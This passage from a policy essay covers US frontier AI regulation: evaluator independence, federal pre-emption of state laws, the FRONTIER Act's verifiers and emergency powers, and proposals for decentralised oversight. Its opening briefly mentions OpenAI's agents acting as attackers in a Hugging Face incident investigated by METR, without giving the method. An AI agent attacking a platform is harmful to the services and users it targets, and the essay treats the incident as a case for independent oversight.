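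Even outsiders may depend on the company they investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of model access that OpenAI provided for free, and that METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attacking agents. METR's findings weren't necessarily wrong, but few evaluators could afford such work without the company's help, and a model might miss faults that it shares with related models.

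Changing who chooses and pays the evaluators would help. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund instead of by the factory, they reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The researchers also had other people recheck some of the auditors' readings, which is easier to do for smoke than for an AI model's hidden abilities. Still, the experiment is good evidence that companies should not pick their own auditors.

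### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without help from Congress. Overriding state law with federal law, called pre-emption, normally requires a statute or a valid federal rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

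In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The proposal is not a statute, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

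Lawsuits can still push a state to weaken its law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge had decided the cases. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the suits may not have been decisive. But a single state facing both the federal government and a wealthy company may prefer to weaken its law rather than defend it in court.

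### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall as written.

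The July bill narrowed the pre-emption to frontier safety and sorted developers into three tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties (higher tiers also have the lower tiers' duties) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and have an annual audit |
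| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Give a licensed verifier access to records at any time |

A new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license the verifiers. Developers who broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

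A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, which is only about 7% of OpenAI's daily computing costs, but wilful defiance would also be a crime.

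The bill would give the federal government a power it lacks under the voluntary framework, but would also limit that power. No federal official other than the Secretary could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. A president who wanted to punish a disobedient company would need the Secretary's written finding and could lose in court. This protection is useful but incomplete, because the Secretary answers to the president and officials could give a different reason for acting.

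The bill's weakest part is its standard for verifiers, who would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could forecast enormous benefits from almost any model, and the people who bear the risk might not receive the benefits. A limit on the risk itself would be harder for companies to argue away.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that it would require developers who spent at least $5 billion on AI over three years to admit on-site assessors and let them examine internal models and question staff. Companies would choose their own assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would assign them once enough assessors had licences. If a company failed to fix a persistent problem, the department could hold a hearing and then order it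 to act. This would turn the companies' pledges about embedded evaluators into a legal duty, and the Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the company assign the assessors.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The revised November outline would also set a federal minimum and let states keep laws that protect people more. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic risk reporting, outside auditing and incident reports. Trahan's office described that clause as aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

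If the federal law required reports of all serious incidents within 48 hours, a ceiling would make that the rule everywhere. A floor would let Illinois keep its 24-hour limit for emergencies, but 48 hours would replace its ordinary 72-hour limit. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell whether an annual audit of everything protects people more than a continuous check of a few dangers. Courts would probably have to decide, and companies would have to follow both rules in the meantime.

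Industry groups want a single rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that federal pre-emption of state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

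The argument about cost is much weaker for frontier laboratories than for AI companies in general. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, all closely modelled on one another. Small businesses do not train frontier models. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three separate audits would cost $15 million, or 0.03% of OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026. Conflicting instructions would be a more serious problem than duplication. One state might require a company to publish details of a flaw that another wanted kept secret until the company had fixed it.

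A better argument for federal control is that the dangers cross state borders. Illinois can't protect model weights from foreign spies, and its officials may never see the intelligence that shows a threat. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposed broad pre-emption on the same panel, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

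Fiefia also argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Some evidence supports this. Illinois added audits to the model it took from California and New York, California then wrote rules for auditors, and Trahan now wants assessors inside the laboratories. But the first audits Illinois requires are over a year away, so nobody yet knows how well they work, and Congress would be copying ideas the states had not yet tested.

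Several regulators are also harder to capture than one. Schruers's association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year, and he signed it anyway. If the country had only one regulator, successful lobbying would have removed the protection everywhere. States are not fully independent checks, though, because the same companies lobby all of them and one state can copy flaws from another's law.

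A federal floor seems the better choice for frontier safety because it would give every state the same minimum protection and still let a state respond if federal officials became too weak or too close to the companies. The federal government should probably make the final decisions about information that could help an attacker, because one careless state could expose everyone.

### Prospects in Congress

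In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

The new majorities take over in January, when any bill that has not passed must start again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Losing Obernolte might therefore outweigh the benefit of the bill's stronger audits. States may move faster, because Democrats also took full control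 of six more state governments.

### Bounded decentralisation

The argument over pre-emption is about which decisions need a central authority. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes at length from Alex Chalmers's Cosmos Institute essay on this question. Chalmers criticises groups such as the AI Now Institute, which want to move authority from companies and regulators to the communities most affected by AI. He thinks these groups do not explain when expertise is legitimate or how to prevent capture.

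Chalmers wants each decision made by those with the relevant knowledge. Most questions concern how people use AI, and he would leave these to existing professional bodies, universities and open-source communities, each within its own field. A medical body could decide when doctors may rely on a model's diagnosis, and a bar association could do the same for legal advice. He would give a few questions, such as the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to a state or group of states. Belshaw calls this bounded decentralisation, because local bodies work within limits that a central authority can enforce.

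Chalmers expects these professional bodies to give the laboratories "many masters" instead of one regulator they could capture. That would work best when the laboratories need the bodies' members as customers. If hospitals refused to buy a model until its developer allowed independent tests, the developer would have a strong reason to agree. But professional bodies can protect their members' jobs at the public's expense, and the people a system harms may notice faults that professionals miss. Communities should therefore have some way to challenge a professional body's decisions, even if they do not make them.

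Customers also have limited power over laboratories, because a medical body cannot see a model that a company uses only for its own research, and a company far enough ahead might not need hospitals' money. Chalmers accepts that checks on use cannot undo the concentration of development in a few laboratories. His plan therefore still needs a central body that can inspect unreleased models, and the United States does not have one that companies must obey. The on-site assessors in Trahan's outline would come closest, provided they could report to state officials and Congress as well as to the Commerce Department, so that one administration could not suppress their findings.
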